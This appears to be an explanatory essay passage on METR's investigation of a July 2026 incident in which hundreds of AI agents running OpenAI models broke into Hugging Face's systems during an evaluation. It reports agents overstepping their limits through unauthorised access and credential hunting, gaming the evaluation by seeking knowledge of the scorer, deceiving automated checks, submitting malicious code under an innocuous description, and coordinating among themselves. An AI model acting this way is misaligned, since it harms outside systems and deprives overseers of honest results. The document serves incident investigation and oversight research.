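METR could not rerun or look inside the deactivated model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it judged motive by reading what the agents had written.

The team had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour for new arrivals, on the morning of 11 July. The agents recorded every reason each attacker gave for joining, so most attackers appear in several rows.

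| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts at the task | 89 |
| Getting credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
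| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows are too close to settle the question. METR then had the reading agents choose each attacker's main reason. About 60% were mainly after the scorer, and roughly 30% after solutions or other agents' records. METR warned that it had not checked these classifications carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer had judged them.

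The circumstances support METR's view. Many attackers were already confident their tasks were impossible, so a solution would have been of little use to them. One coordinating agent seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after others found no connection between its systems and the programs in the evaluation. But that agent's run ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

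The 100 attackers were not a random sample of the 700, and they joined after others had started the attack. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have begun two days earlier, when the agent that founded the message board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. OpenAI's explanation, that the agents were trying to get solutions, may explain why the search began better than it explains why so many agents later joined the attack.

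The AI readers' tendency to adopt an agent's viewpoint may also have skewed the count. One attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The agent that summarised this for METR did not make clear that the submission was deceptive, and a second agent suggested that the first agent had exaggerated the problem, because other attackers had approved the submission. If the readers were generally too charitable, they might have recorded the reasons attackers gave and missed less flattering ones.

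A rerun could test METR's finding. Investigators would truthfully tell half of a new group of agents that no scorer would read their transcripts. If the original agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, the informed agents should submit the flag they had computed and leave Hugging Face alone. If the original agents wanted real solutions, the informed agents should still look for them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the attackers, was available for such a test, but its behaviour might not match that of the deactivated model.

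A reader of an essay by one of the investigators, originally published on Planned Obsolescence, offered the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating or influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This is compatible with METR's finding, but it doesn't distinguish an agent trying to complete its task from one that wants to do what it was asked, which would eventually report that it could not do an impossible task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

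Whether this was scheming depends on which part of the definition matters most. The agents knowingly pursued an unwanted goal without instruction. They often tried to deceive automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people. METR's inquiry did not cover training, so the incident offers little evidence for the most alarming claim in the scheming literature, that agents try to influence their own training.

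### Drafting a finding

The distinction between act, intent and motive works for this incident if investigators define intent narrowly. An agent intends a result if it chooses an action in order to bring that result about. This leaves open whether the agent is conscious. Using the Australian bureau's probability words, a report on the breach could state:

| Question | Draft finding | Strength |
|---|---|---|
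| Act | Agents running OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. | Certain, so no qualifying word |
| Intent | The agents that led the attack very likely meant to gain this access and knew that it was outside their task. | Very likely |
| Motive | Learning how the scorer worked was likely the most common main reason for joining. | Likely |
| Wider tendency | The investigation could not determine whether the model would attack outside systems in other circumstances. | Undetermined |

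Both companies' records support the finding on the act. The finding that the access was intentional is almost certain, because nobody breaks into several systems in sequence by accident. The claim about knowledge is weaker, because METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for evidence of it. Checking a sample of the classifications by hand would strengthen the finding on motive. That finding also needs careful wording, because METR's 60% is the share of agents with a given motive, not the probability that METR is right.

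The same evidence could support a much more alarming sentence, such as "the model schemed against its developer". That sentence would merge all four findings, so readers could not tell which part was certain.

### Compared with an air investigation

AI investigators can have a far more complete record than air investigators. METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and traced 93 of them to the exact action that posted them. The EgyptAir data recorder, by contrast, did not store the position of the control columns. If the developer lets them run the system, AI investigators can also measure how often it does something instead of estimating the rate from a handful of crashes.

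AI investigators lack the independence of an air accident bureau, since METR depended on OpenAI for its evidence and its terms. They also lack an agreed vocabulary like that of Annex 13, which defines "accident" and "cause" for every State. Google DeepMind, for example, classed one behaviour as accident risk, while its critics regard it as an early form of misalignment. Without shared definitions, two competent teams could study the same logs and publish opposite conclusions.

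Even if investigators agreed on a definition of intent, they would still have to decide whose intent to describe. A pilot is one person with one history, but a model may run as thousands of agents. In July, one such agent refused to join an attack that hundreds of others carried out, so a finding that "the model intended" the breach would be false for that agent. It is more accurate to report how many runs pursued the goal, under what instructions and with what tools.

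In a July 2026 post, METR had set out what an investigation of an AI system's tendencies should cover. Its inquiry at OpenAI did not examine the role of training. It also left out two of the questions in the post, which were whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would probably need the model to answer these two questions. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model, which suggests that the model still exists and that an authority with the power to demand access could test it.
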